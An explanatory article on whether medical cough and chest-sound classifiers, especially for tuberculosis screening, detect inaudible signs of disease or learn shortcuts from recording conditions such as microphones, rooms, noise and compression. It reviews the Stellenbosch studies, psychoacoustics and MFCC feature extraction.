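# Medical sound classifiers that learn from cues people cannot hear

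## What is a shortcut, and what can a computer measure in a sound that people cannot hear?

Medical sound classifiers are computer programs that use a recording of a person's cough, breathing, heartbeat or speech to estimate how likely that person is to have a particular disease. For example, a health worker might ask a patient to cough into a phone, which displays an estimated risk of tuberculosis a few seconds later. The health worker and the patient both hear the cough, but they can't tell from the sound whether the estimate is right.

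Tuberculosis is a bacterial infection, mainly of the lungs. It is most common in poor places, where the laboratory tests that confirm it are hard to afford, and most people who take those tests are coughing for some other reason. This has led to interest in a triage test, a cheap first test that decides who takes the expensive one. Pahar, Klopper and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Cough Classification for Tuberculosis Screening in a Real-World Environment*, tried to build one based on sound. Two health workers without technical training recorded 51 patients in an outdoor booth next to a road at a busy Cape Town clinic. They used a field recorder and an external microphone, though the eventual plan is to use a phone. Each patient counted to ten, coughed, took a few deep breaths and coughed again. Sixteen had tuberculosis and 35 had other illnesses that cause coughing. The best model separated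 the two groups well, and Pahar and colleagues concluded that it relied partly on acoustic information that people cannot hear.

That information may be a real sign of disease. Lung diseases can narrow or block the airways, which can change the sound of a cough, and people might not hear part of that change. The information may instead come from an acquisition factor, meaning anything about how a recording was made, such as the device, file format, room or staff. If an acquisition factor happened to correlate with tuberculosis in the training recordings, a model could score well by detecting that factor while learning very little about lungs.

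### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no stable link to the disease, so it stops predicting the label when recording conditions change. The label is the answer attached to each recording, here "tuberculosis" or "not tuberculosis".

The classic example of a shortcut is Clever Hans, a horse that answered sums in front of German crowds in the early 1900s by tapping a hoof. A commission of thirteen people, including a circus manager and a zoo director, found no trick. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied what the horse could see and what the questioner knew. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not. He also failed when the questioner did not know the answer. Without realizing it, questioners tensed up as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when Hans reached it, and he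 used this change as his cue to stop.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, collect other examples, including laboratory rats that seemed to navigate a maze by the colours of its walls but were smelling the paint. They also trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance once the shapes moved, because it had learned where the shapes were and ignored what they looked like.

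Shortcut learning differs from overfitting, the more familiar failure in which a model learns accidents of its training examples. An overfitted model does badly on new examples from the same source, but a model that relies on a shortcut can still do well on them because they contain the shortcut too. Internal validation, which means testing on held-out people from the same dataset, therefore detects overfitting but not shortcuts. External validation, which means testing on people recorded in an independent study, can expose a shortcut if that study does not happen to share it. Geirhos and colleagues point out that even very large datasets usually contain numerous opportunities for shortcuts, so collecting more data of the same kind does little to solve the problem.

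*Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, gives an example from chest X-rays. The team trained networks to find signs of pneumonia on images from two hospital systems. The pneumonia rate was 34.2% in images from Mount Sinai and 1.2% in those from the National Institutes of Health. Another network could tell which system an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. The hospital system was a confounder, a factor linked to both the disease label and the data (in this report, the sound) that makes the two look related. Ranking the images by hospital system alone gave an ROC-AUC of 0.861. The ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it; 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

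The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on held-out images from those hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The second figure is rough (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885) because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images, and a drop between hospitals can have other causes, such as a different mix of patients. Zech and colleagues got stronger evidence by resampling the images to vary the pneumonia rate at each hospital while holding the overall rate constant. When the rates were equal, the model performed consistently on the Indiana images. When they differed about tenfold, its score rose on images from the training hospitals but not on those from Indiana.

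### From the cough to the number

A microphone turns air pressure into a voltage, and the recorder measures that voltage at regular intervals. The Cape Town recorder did so 44,100 times a second, a sampling rate of 44.1 kilohertz (kHz). One hertz (Hz) is one cycle per second, and a kilohertz is 1,000 Hz. A digital recording can hold frequencies only up to half its sampling rate, in this case 22,050 Hz.

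Software then cuts the measurements into short frames. A frame of 2,048 samples lasts 46 milliseconds, so the average cough in the Cape Town set, at 0.77 seconds, fills about sixteen of them. For each frame, the Fourier transform calculates the energy at each frequency in steps of 21.5 Hz, which is 44,100 divided by 2,048. Longer frames give finer frequency steps but less precise timing. Pahar and colleagues tried lengths from 256 to 4,096 samples. The results for all the frames, placed side by side, make a spectrogram, a picture of the sound's energy at each frequency over time.

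Many systems next compress the frequency axis to resemble hearing, which distinguishes low frequencies more finely than high ones. The mel scale does this with the formula

m = 2595 log₁₀(1 + f/700)

where f is the frequency in Hz and m the result in mels. The step from 1,000 to 2,000 Hz covers about 521 mels, and the equally wide step from 7,000 to 8,000 Hz only about 138. (Pahar and colleagues print the formula without the logarithm. That would make the scale a straight line, so it is presumably a slip.)

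A bank of overlapping filters, evenly spaced in mels, adds up the energy in each band. The software takes the logarithm of each total and applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes the resulting curve as a sum of cosine waves, from broad to fine. The sizes of the broader waves are the mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, or MFCCs. They summarise the shape of a sound's spectrum on a scale modelled on hearing. Thirteen coefficients is a common choice, and the Cape Town group tried 13, 26 and 39. They subtracted each coefficient's long-term average, which compensates for some of the microphone's constant effect on the spectrum. They also added the speed and acceleration with which each coefficient changes, so 26 coefficients gave 78 numbers.

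A deep neural network often starts from the spectrogram instead and learns to reduce it to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the recording. Unlike an MFCC, which measures something we can roughly describe, these numbers come with no description of what they measure.

Either way, the last stage turns a list of numbers into a probability. Logistic regression, the simplest of the five methods in the Cape Town study and also the most accurate, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the products together with a constant, and converts the total t into

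P = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, 2 gives 0.88 and −2 gives 0.12. Pahar and colleagues averaged the probabilities over the frames of each cough and compared the average with a threshold. They classified a patient as having tuberculosis if more than half of the coughs were above the threshold, or if the average over all of the patient's frames was high enough.

Training gives a large weight to whatever numbers separated the two groups of recordings, whether they reflect the lungs or the room.

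### What the accuracy figures measure

Someone has to choose the threshold, and a lower one flags more people both with and without the disease. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. For a community triage test for tuberculosis, the World Health Organization asks for at least 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. If 100 of 1,000 people have the disease, a test that just meets this standard flags 90 of the 100 and misses 10. It clears 630 of the 900 people without the disease, and the other 270 go for a laboratory test they did not need.

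The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (100% minus specificity) for every possible threshold. The ROC-AUC is the area under that curve, so it does not depend on any one threshold. The best Cape Town model had an ROC-AUC of 0.94, and at one threshold it had 93% sensitivity and 95% specificity, above the World Health Organization's minimum. These figures measure how well a score sorts people, but they don't show why it sorts them well. Sorting people using only a list of hospitals gave an ROC-AUC of 0.861.

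### Four meanings of "imperceptible"

An imperceptible cue is a property of a recording that a model can measure but a listener cannot hear or does not notice. The cue may be a real sign of disease or a shortcut. Many shortcuts are easy to perceive. Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, list chest tubes, which show that a patient is already being treated, and the ink that clinicians draw around suspicious patches of skin.

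Medical images also contain hidden cues. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) note in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* that networks can tell a person's sex and race from a brain scan, which clinicians generally cannot do reliably. They add that most methods for locating shortcuts assume a cue that people can see. They also cite work on clinical tasks in which models encoded age or sex, but this did not always lead to unfair predictions. So showing that a model can detect a cue does not show that its diagnosis depends on it.

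For sound, "imperceptible" can mean four quite different things.

Some sounds are too high or too low for people to hear. A young person hears from roughly 20 to 20,000 Hz, and the upper limit falls with age. A recording sampled at 44.1 kHz extends to 22,050 Hz, so it can contain a narrow band at the top that nobody hears and a wider one that a middle-aged clinician cannot hear. A recording sampled at 16 kHz stops at 8,000 Hz and has no such band. If a model finds a cue in it that people cannot hear, the cue must either lie below 20 Hz or be imperceptible for a reason other than its frequency.

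Other sounds are within range but too faint to hear, or something louder masks them. The usual account of masking treats the inner ear as a row of filters, each passing a narrow band of frequencies. Isserstedt, Schell-Majoor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Characterizing Suprathreshold Auditory Function* that, on this account, only noise within the same filter as a sound can hide it. They caution that the model assumes fixed filters, whereas those of a healthy ear change with the level of the sound. Loud sounds also hide what comes just after them. Oxenham and Shera (2003), in *Estimates of Human Cochlear Tuning at Low Levels*, found that a loud enough burst of noise made listeners miss a faint tone that began 5 milliseconds after the burst ended. A cough is a loud burst followed by quieter sounds, so it could hide some of them in the same way.

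A spectrogram has no such after-effect. Noise at the same frequency still swamps a faint component, but a computer can average over hundreds of frames to find a small difference that isn't detectable in any single frame. Whether a sound is too faint to hear also depends on the playback. A clinician with headphones and the volume turned up will hear things that she would miss across a room.

A computer can also separate frequencies more finely than the ear does. The widths of the ear's filters limit how well a person can pick apart sounds that occur together. Oxenham and Shera give a widely used formula for that width, which Glasberg and Moore published in 1990:

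bandwidth in Hz = 24.7 (4.37F + 1)

with F, the frequency at the filter's centre, in kHz. It describes young listeners with normal hearing at moderate sound levels and, according to *Treatment Tone Spacing and Acute Effects of Acoustic Coordinated Reset Stimulation*, a study of tinnitus patients, it predicts measured widths well from about 50 to 15,000 Hz. At 1 kHz the width comes to 133 Hz and at 8 kHz to 888 Hz. The 46-millisecond frame has a value every 21.5 Hz. About six of its steps fit inside one of the ear's filters at 1 kHz, and about 41 at 8 kHz.

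The gap between the ear and the computer may be smaller than this. Oxenham and Shera measured narrower filters in their eight listeners when they played the noise before the tone instead of together with it. The widths were roughly 100 Hz for a 1 kHz tone and 400 Hz for an 8 kHz tone, and they argue that these values are closer to the ear's real tuning for quiet sounds. Most software also fades the edges of each frame, which blurs neighbouring frequency steps together. The computer still separates frequencies more finely than the ear, especially high ones.

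A classifier may not receive all this detail, because the mel filters discard much of it. Forty mel filters covering the full range up to 22,050 Hz would be about 144 Hz apart near 1 kHz and 740 Hz apart near 8 kHz, close to the widths of the ear's own filters. Pahar and colleagues also tried up to 200 filters spaced evenly in hertz, which puts neighbouring filters about 110 Hz apart when all 200 are used. That is much finer than the ear at 8 kHz but only slightly finer at 1 kHz.

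The comparison also does not show that a listener would miss the difference, because people can detect changes in pitch far smaller than the width of a filter. In a message to a mailing list of hearing researchers, Kaernbach (2009) gave thresholds for pure tones of 0.43% at 250 Hz and 0.89% at 100 Hz. The threshold at 250 Hz is a change of about 1 Hz, while the formula gives a filter 52 Hz wide at that frequency. A course text, *Introduction To The Psychophysics of Hearing*, gives the detectable change for a 2 kHz tone as 10 Hz, where the filter is 241 Hz wide.

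These facts are compatible because the width of a filter determines whether a person can separate two sounds present at once. In a pitch comparison, the listener hears one tone at a time, and a small shift in frequency changes the responses of several filters and the timing of nerve impulses. Even when the ear cannot separate two simultaneous tones, people hear them beat or sound rough. A listener might therefore hear a spectral detail finer than the ear's filters as a slight change in pitch or timbre. Finding out whether this happens requires playing the sounds to people and asking what they hear.

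Finally, some sounds are audible but go unnoticed because people are listening to the cough, such as the hum of a fan or the length of the silence before the cough. A model processes the hum and the silence as numbers, just as it does the cough. Clever Hans relied on a similar cue, the questioner's posture, which was in plain view the whole time but went unnoticed.

Pahar and colleagues looked for some cues of this sort. In an earlier study, the group had found that tuberculosis patients' coughs were longer than those of healthy people. In the Cape Town recordings, the difference nearly vanished. Coughs lasted 0.74 seconds on average with tuberculosis and 0.78 without, and contained 2.42 and 2.25 separate bursts. The coughs were 33.3 decibels above the background in one group and 33.9 in the other, a tiny difference compared with the spread within each group. All the recordings came from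 the same booth, and their dates and times were unrelated to the diagnosis. These results make cough length and the amount of background noise unlikely shortcuts in that dataset. However, the checks compare averages, and two recordings with the same amount of noise can contain different kinds, such as traffic in one and voices in the other.

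## What is the evidence that medical classifiers use sound that listeners cannot hear?

The claim about coughs comes mostly from one research group, at Stellenbosch University near Cape Town. In a master's thesis, *Lung health diagnosis through cough sound analysis*, Botha (2017) trained classifiers to separate the coughs of 17 tuberculosis patients from those of 21 healthy people. Some classifiers used MFCCs, whose mel scale roughly imitates hearing. Others used filterbank energies, which measure the energy in a series of frequency bands that the group spaces evenly in hertz. The classifiers using filterbank energies did better, which Botha wrote "could indicate" that coughs contain diagnostic information people cannot hear.

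A year later, *Detection of tuberculosis by automatic cough sound analysis* (Botha, Theron and colleagues, 2018) made the claim slightly more firmly, reporting that its experiments "suggest" the classifiers use information that listeners cannot hear. By 2021, Pahar and colleagues, from the same group, had concluded that this was true at least "to some extent". But in their comparison MFCCs outperformed filterbank energies, the opposite of the earlier result.

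Opposite results led to the same conclusion because both arguments treat 13 MFCCs as a stand-in for human hearing. The earlier work had tried only 13 coefficients, with their speeds and accelerations, and filterbank energies beat them. In 2021, 26 coefficients beat 13. Both times, the researchers inferred from the better performance that the model was using information the ear misses. That inference holds only if the more detailed features really did better and the detail that 13 coefficients leave out is inaudible.

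### Did the extra detail help?

Botha's best ROC-AUC was 0.95, using just five filterbank energies, but it came from only 38 people. The thesis's best combined system, which added clinical measurements to the sound, correctly classified 14 of the 17 patients and 17 of the 21 healthy people. Identifying one more or one fewer patient would have changed its sensitivity by about six percentage points. The healthy people also had no lung disease at all, so they differed from the patients in much more than tuberculosis.

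The filterbank energies could have outperformed the MFCCs even if every useful band were audible. Each filterbank energy describes a single band, so a selection procedure can keep five useful bands and drop the rest. Each MFCC is a weighted sum over all the bands, so noise anywhere in the spectrum affects every coefficient.

Pahar and colleagues reported results for several types of model and several numbers of coefficients. These are the best ROC-AUCs for each combination they listed:

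| Model | 13 MFCCs | 26 MFCCs | 39 MFCCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Multilayer perceptron (a small neural network) | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Support vector machine | not listed | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Convolutional neural network | not listed | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The paper describes the gain from extra coefficients as consistent, which is true from 13 to 26, but all four models did worse with 39 than with 26. The 39 coefficients include the first 26, so no information was lost. More likely, the additional coefficients gave the models more chance patterns to learn from a group of only 51 patients. That plausibly explains the drop, but it also means that these scores are a poor measure of how much diagnostic detail the sound contains.

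The gain from using 26 coefficients instead of 13 is uncertain. For logistic regression it was 0.06, about the same as the standard deviation across the five test groups (0.05 to 0.06). Each group had about ten patients, about three of them with tuberculosis. Two logistic regression runs with 26 coefficients and the same frame length scored 0.86 and 0.78, so changing other settings affected the score more than doubling the number of coefficients did.

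Pahar and colleagues then added features one at a time, always choosing the one that improved the score most. The best score, 0.94, needed 23 features, but the first four came close. These were the 3rd, 11th and 12th coefficients and the speed at which the 14th changes. Three of the four belong to the standard 13, so features meant to represent ordinary hearing could provide most of the performance. The next four choices were the 5th, 17th, 7th and 18th coefficients, so the higher ones did add something.

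Pahar and colleagues suggest that MFCCs beat filterbank energies this time because of a correction unrelated to hearing. The microphone did not stay in the booth overnight, so its position varied a little between recordings. Subtracting each coefficient's average removes some of that variation, and only the MFCCs were corrected this way.

In a third comparison from the same group, *TB or not TB?* (Frost, Theron and Niesler, 2022) pooled the two datasets, for a total of 74 people and 1,564 coughs. Mel-spectrograms, which record the energy in bands spaced evenly in mels, a scale modelled on hearing, did better than both filterbank energies and MFCCs for every model tested. The comparison with filterbank energies is the fairest test of the frequency scale, because neither involves the cosine transform and they differ mainly in how they space the bands. The result is hard to reconcile with Botha's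 original reasoning, but it does not show that the models used only audible detail. The best settings had between 80 and 180 mel bands, and even 80 bands covering the range up to 22,050 Hz are only about 73 Hz apart near 1 kHz, where the standard formula gives the ear's filter a width of 133 Hz.

### What do thirteen coefficients leave out?

The number 13 is a convention from speech recognition. To recognise a word, a computer mostly needs the broad shape of the spectrum, which reflects the position of the tongue and lips. Finer detail often reflects the pitch of the voice, which people can hear. But an English word is the same word whether it is spoken high or low, so engineers discard much of that detail. Frost (2023), in *Deep Learning Based Methods for Tuberculosis Cough Classification*, remarks that cough researchers overwhelmingly use MFCCs even though engineers designed them for speech.

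We can work out roughly how fine the extra detail is. Coefficient number k measures how closely the spectrum matches a cosine wave that completes k/2 cycles across the range of the mel filters. If the filters cover everything from 0 to 22,050 Hz, that range is 3,923 mels, and one cycle covers

2 × 3,923 / k mels

The 13th coefficient describes a ripple 604 mels wide, the 26th one of 302 mels, and the 39th one of 201 mels. Near 1 kHz, 302 mels is about 457 Hz, more than three times the width of the ear's filter. Near 8 kHz, it is about 2,340 Hz, while the ear's filter is 888 Hz wide. Even the 39th coefficient's ripple is wider than the ear's filter, at about 300 Hz near 1 kHz and 1,550 Hz near 8 kHz.

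So the coefficients that a set of 13 leaves out describe patterns that are still broader than the ear's filters, and the ear has the frequency resolution to pick them up. A particular pattern might be too weak to hear, because a ripple of half a decibel is a small change however wide it is, but counting coefficients does not measure a pattern's strength.

### Energy above 8 kHz

Frost and colleagues tried to find out directly what their network had learned. The network processed each cough frame by frame, keeping a running memory, and used an attention mechanism to give some moments more weight than others. After training it, they froze its weights, gave it a blank spectrogram of 80 frames, and adjusted the spectrogram until the output was as close as possible to "tuberculosis". They repeated this for "not tuberculosis" and compared the two idealised coughs.

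The idealised tuberculosis cough had more energy below 500 Hz and between 1.8 and 3.3 kHz. The other had more between 1.2 and 1.8 kHz and above 3.7 kHz, including frequencies above 8 kHz. Frost and colleagues point out that 8 kHz is far above the typical range of speech. The finding suggests that a phone or file format that drops high frequencies might remove something the network uses. But 8 kHz is well within the range of human hearing, so the finding does not suggest that the network uses sound people cannot hear.

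The idealised coughs also show only which inputs push this network towards each answer. They are not recordings, and a network can respond strongly to patterns that real coughs rarely contain. Finding out whether people without tuberculosis have more energy above 8 kHz in their coughs would require measuring real coughs.

If classifiers do use sound that listeners cannot hear, the recording site might be part of the reason. The first dataset came from a noise-isolated facility and the second from a booth beside a busy road. According to the original studies, 35 of the 56 people without tuberculosis (63%) were recorded in the roadside booth, compared with only 16 of the 33 people with it (48%). Frost and colleagues removed some recordings before pooling the datasets, so their proportions differ. They also made sure that both sites appeared in the training and test groups. This was a sensible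 way to test whether the model worked at both sites, but a network that had learned something about the site could use it in the test too.

Frost and colleagues think the signal comes from the lungs, because the attention mechanism gave most weight to the first burst of each cough. Earlier research traces that burst to the bronchi, the large airways inside the lungs. This is suggestive, but the first burst is also loud and spans many frequencies, so it carries plenty of information about the microphone and the speaker's throat as well. Pahar and colleagues had found that dividing coughs into sections did not improve classification, and took this to mean that every phase of the cough was equally useful.

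Frost's thesis also tested for a non-medical cue, the patient's identity. A model trained on many coughs from each person can learn to recognise the person and link them to their diagnosis. Frost found clear evidence that the models learned identity alongside whatever they learned about tuberculosis. Training methods that discouraged this made no significant difference to performance, which is some evidence that the models did not rely mainly on identity.

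None of these networks matched the main results of the original studies. On 25 held-out people from the pooled data, logistic regression had an ROC-AUC of 0.77 and the best network had 0.86. Frost reports that no model in the thesis could meet the World Health Organization's standard, even with a threshold chosen after seeing the test results. *Predicting Tuberculosis from Real-World Cough Audio Recordings and Metadata* (2023) used a far larger collection of phone recordings from Africa and Asia and reports an ROC-AUC of about 0.70 from coughs alone. The signal, whatever it is, appears to be weaker than the first small studies implied.

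### What can people tell from a cough?

The Stellenbosch group (Pahar and colleagues) tested human listening only informally. They listened to their recordings, asked several medical practitioners for their opinions, and came to think that tuberculosis coughs have no obvious distinguishing feature, in contrast to croup, a childhood illness with a cough like a seal's bark.

*The description of cough sounds by healthcare professionals* (Smith, Ashurst and colleagues, 2006) reports a more formal experiment with other diseases. At two English chest centres, 22 respiratory doctors and 31 nurses, physiotherapists and physiologists listened to nine short sequences of coughs from patients with conditions such as asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). They heard each sequence three times and chose a diagnosis from a list of eight. They were right 34% of the time. Guessing would give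 12.5%, so the staff could tell the conditions apart to some extent, but not well enough to be much use in a clinic. Doctors did not do significantly better than the others.

The same people did much better on some other questions, correctly identifying the patient's sex 93% of the time and whether mucus was present 76% of the time. They also used similar words for coughs with similar acoustic properties, even when the diseases were different. So they could hear differences between the coughs but could not turn them into diagnoses. A wrong diagnosis is therefore weak evidence that a listener cannot hear the relevant sound.

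Their results for wheezing make this clearer. A wheeze is a sustained musical tone. The wheezes that Smith and colleagues measured were between 632 and 1,193 Hz, in the middle of the hearing range, and lasted from 0.2 seconds to nearly 2 seconds. They were easy to see on a spectrogram. But going by the published counts, staff chose the word "wheezy" for only 40% of the coughs that contained a wheeze, and for 19% of those that did not. Smith and colleagues suggest this is because health workers are used to listening for wheezes in breathing, not in coughs. A classifier that detected the tone could beat most of these professionals without using any sound that people cannot hear.

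Training might close some of that gap. Smith and colleagues mention an earlier study in which five physicians, after a brief lesson with an audio-visual display, could tell asthma coughs from chronic bronchitis coughs. Nobody had tested them before the lesson, so we don't know how much they improved, and they may just have been hearing mucus. Still, clinicians may often be unable to hear a difference because nobody has taught them to.

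Members of the public seem to do worse, though on a different question. *Sounds of sickness* (Michalak, Sng and colleagues, 2020) examined whether people can tell infectious coughs and sneezes from harmless ones. According to Science News Explores' *Ah-choo! Healthy sneezes, coughs sound just like sick ones to us*, several hundred people judged YouTube clips of more than 200 sick and healthy people and did no better than chance. The University of Michigan's news release about the research, also titled *Sounds of sickness*, gives the average as about four correct out of ten, slightly below chance. Both accounts say the listeners were fairly confident in their answers. They tended to hear infection in sounds they found disgusting.

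These experiments make it plausible that a computer could diagnose coughs better than a person. They can't show that a particular classifier uses an imperceptible cue, because the listeners did not hear the coughs that the classifier had sorted, and neither experiment tested recognition of tuberculosis. Smith and colleagues also used recordings sampled at 16 kHz, which contain nothing above 8 kHz, so their listeners could not hear the band that Frost and colleagues drew attention to.

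### The case for inaudible signs of disease

There is good reason to expect that some signs of disease are too subtle to hear. Frost's thesis describes an experiment in which researchers played tones into people's mouths and measured how well they travelled through the airways. Tones at 650 Hz passed strongly through everyone's airways, but tones at 2,500 Hz did so only in healthy non-smokers. The researchers suspected that mucus was damping the higher tones in everyone else. Both frequencies are easy to hear, but a clinician listening to a single cough has no healthy version of it for comparison, and might not notice if one part of the spectrum were a few decibels weaker.

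It is less clear that tuberculosis classifiers detect this effect. Extra mucus should reduce the energy around 2,500 Hz, but the idealised tuberculosis cough had more energy there than the idealised cough without the disease. Most people in the comparison group also had lung disease and may have had as much mucus or more, so this result does not quite contradict the mucus explanation. Still, what the network responds to does not simply match the best available physical explanation.

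In *AI-powered digital stethoscopes*, a commentary in the journal *Med*, Barrett, Qin and colleagues (2025) are optimistic about inaudible signs, more so in chest sounds than in coughs. They say that coughing occurs in too many illnesses to distinguish them well, and that cough algorithms perform differently across devices and settings. A stethoscope goes directly on the chest. Ordinary ones fail to transmit some faint sounds, but digital ones can amplify up to eight times better, and an algorithm might then pick out signs that a doctor would miss. It is physically reasonable that a doctor would miss some signs because they are faint, but amplification may also make some of these sounds audible to the doctor.

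In one of their most impressive examples, a London study, an algorithm detected signs of heart failure from electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. It had an ROC-AUC of 0.85, a sensitivity of 82.7% and a specificity of 79.9%. The digital stethoscope could record electrocardiograms as well as sound. The study shows that a computer can find signs of a weakly pumping heart in a quick bedside recording, but it is not evidence about sound because the algorithm analysed only electrical activity.

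A randomised trial in Nigeria comes closer to the evidence we would want. It involved 1,232 women who were pregnant or had recently given birth, some of whom had cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. Screening with an AI-enabled stethoscope found almost twice as many cases as routine care, and the system had 95.7% sensitivity for weak pumping by the left side of the heart. This benefits patients whatever signals the algorithm used. But Barrett and colleagues do not separate the effect of heart sounds from that of any electrical recording, and finding more cases does not rule out that doctors could have heard the same signs.

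The commentary's evidence for lungs has a different weakness. In Malawi, an algorithm detected abnormal lung sounds in children with severe pneumonia with 96.3% sensitivity and 66.7% specificity. A panel of physicians provided the correct answers, so the algorithm was learning to match what people hear. A study like this can't reveal an inaudible sign, because if the algorithm detected one in a child whose lungs sounded normal to the panel, the result would count as an error.

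A laboratory test for tuberculosis avoids that problem. Barrett and colleagues found only two studies of AI stethoscopes for tuberculosis, both of the same product. In South Africa it had 89.9% sensitivity and 50.4% specificity against a molecular test. In a later study in Peru, South Africa, Uganda and Vietnam, the figures were 76.7% and 50.0%. Flagging half of all people at random would give 50% for both, so the device detects something, but it falls well short of the 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity that the World Health Organization asks of a triage test. These scores don't show whether the device detects a faint sound from damaged lungs, an obvious crackle that any doctor would recognise, or a difference in how staff made the recordings.

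Listening to the recordings more carefully would help with the obvious crackle, but not with choosing between the other two. In Cape Town, for example, staff covered the microphone with a new N95 mask for each patient, and Pahar and colleagues judged by ear that the mask did not substantially affect the sound. There is no sign that the masks differed between patients with and without tuberculosis. But if they had, and if one type had slightly weakened the sound around 2,500 Hz, a listener could have missed it as easily as the damping caused by mucus, and a model could have used either. We therefore cannot tell whether a cue is a biomarker or a shortcut just because people cannot hear it. Finding out requires tests that vary the recording while the patient's disease stays the same.

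## How does a trace of the recording become a diagnosis?

A recording condition can pass as a sign of disease only if the recording process leaves a trace that a model can measure, and that trace is more common either in recordings of people with the disease or in recordings of people without it. Almost every stage of recording leaves a measurable trace. Whether the trace is associated with the disease depends on how the researchers collected their data.

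### What each stage leaves behind

A microphone picks up a cough directly, then its echoes from the walls, floor and furniture, which last longer in a tiled clinic than in a bedroom full of soft furnishings. It also picks up background noise. Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem (2026) point out in *SpurAudio* that background sound overlaps the sound of interest, whereas an object in a photograph usually occupies a different area from its surroundings. They mixed sounds such as coughs with backgrounds 8 decibels quieter, such as a vacuum cleaner, and tested classifiers that learn a new category from one or five examples. Many classifiers did well when each sound kept its usual background and much worse when the backgrounds changed.

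In *All I Hear is Noise*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) trained a classifier to identify where recordings of people who stutter were made, using only the near-silence left after the speech was removed. Some of the recordings came from a clinic and others from University College London. The classifier identified the site with an F1 score of 0.89. (F1 reflects both how often a classifier is right when it names a category and how many of that category's members it finds; 1.0 is perfect.) With the full recordings it scored 0.85, so it did not need the voices. After noise-reduction software had processed the silence, the score fell to 0.66, which suggests that much of what identified the site was background noise.

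Noise levels can also be ambiguous. *XPPG-PCA* (2025), a paper on rating the severity of speech disorders, notes that impaired speech distributes its energy differently from typical speech. An automatic estimate of how far a voice stands out from the noise can therefore reflect the severity of the disorder as well as the noise in the room.

Every microphone picks up some frequencies more strongly than others, a pattern called its frequency response. In *POLIPHONE*, Salvi, Leonzio and colleagues (2024) played the same speech, music and environmental sounds to 20 phones in an anechoic chamber, a room that absorbs nearly all echoes. The iPhone 12 mini had an almost flat response, while the Huawei P30 and the ROG Phone 5 boosted the frequencies typical of speech. Salvi and colleagues think manufacturers do this to compensate for cheap microphones.

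Two phones of the same model also differ slightly. According to *Mobile Device Identification via Sensor Fingerprinting* (2014), a typical mass-produced microphone can deviate from its specified response by 2 decibels in either direction. *Fingerprinting Smart Devices Through Embedded Acoustic Components* (2014) describes a classifier that identified which of 15 Motorola handsets of the same model had made a recording, with F1 scores of about 0.93 to 0.99. Microphones in newer phones may be more uniform, but giving every clinic the same phone model might still not make the recordings interchangeable.

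The phone's software then changes the sound further. Automatic gain control turns quiet passages up and loud ones down, and noise suppression reduces sound that the software classifies as background. Salvi and colleagues tried to record sound without this processing, but the Moto G9 Power still replaced sound with digital silence wherever it detected no speech. Two other Motorola phones did not. Software like this could delete part of a cough as noise.

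Recorded loudness depends on the gain setting and on how far the person sits from the microphone. Jouaiti and Ma examined a classifier for dysarthria, a speech impairment caused by poor muscle control, and found that its most important features related to loudness. Those features could reflect the recording set-up, although dysarthria also affects how loudly people speak.

A recording sampled at 12 kHz cannot contain frequencies above 6 kHz, and converting the file to a higher rate does not restore them. The highest frequency present can therefore differ between recordings in a dataset that lists the same sampling rate for every file. In the anechoic chamber, the Xiaomi 12 and Xiaomi 12 Pro produced 44.1 kHz files with no content above 8 kHz, while the Xiaomi 12X recorded the higher frequencies normally.

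Lossy compression can have a similar effect. Formats such as MP3 shrink a file by discarding detail that listeners are unlikely to miss, and at low data rates this usually includes the highest frequencies. When the format works as intended, people can't hear what it removed, but the missing band is obvious on a spectrogram. This makes compression an especially likely source of imperceptible cues. *Why ML-based cough models do not generalize* (Zhang, Teijeiro and colleagues, 2026) lists compression among the device differences that can alter a recorded cough, but does not measure its effect separately.

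Finally, somebody cuts the recording into clips. In CODA, a collection of coughs from seven countries in Africa and Asia, Zhang and colleagues found that the cough could be near the beginning, middle or end of its half-second clip. If one site's clips tended to start earlier than another's, the silence before the cough would identify the site. Similarly, *Localized Shortcut Removal* (Müller, Jacobs and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that in a well-known dataset of real and computer-generated speech, the amount of silence at the start of a clip predicts whether the voice is real.

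### Why a microphone is easy to recognise

A simple equation describes most of this chain:

y(t) = x(t) ∗ r(t) ∗ m(t) + n(t)

Here x is the sound leaving the person's mouth, r the response of the room, m the response of the microphone, n the noise and y the recording. The room's response is the series of weakening echoes that a single sharp click would produce. We can treat any sound as a rapid succession of clicks of different strengths. Giving each click its own echoes and adding everything up is called convolution, written ∗. The microphone's response works the same way over much shorter times.

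The Fourier transform turns convolution into multiplication, and taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition. With noise ignored, the log spectrum of frame i at frequency f is approximately

log|Yᵢ(f)| = log|Xᵢ(f)| + log|R(f)| + log|M(f)|

Only the first term on the right changes from frame to frame. The microphone adds the same amount at a given frequency to every frame, and so does the room if nobody moves. *Robust Feature Learning on Long-Duration Sounds for Acoustic Scene Classification* (2021) gives essentially this derivation and notes that the constant carries over to MFCCs. (This is why the Cape Town group subtracted each coefficient's average.)

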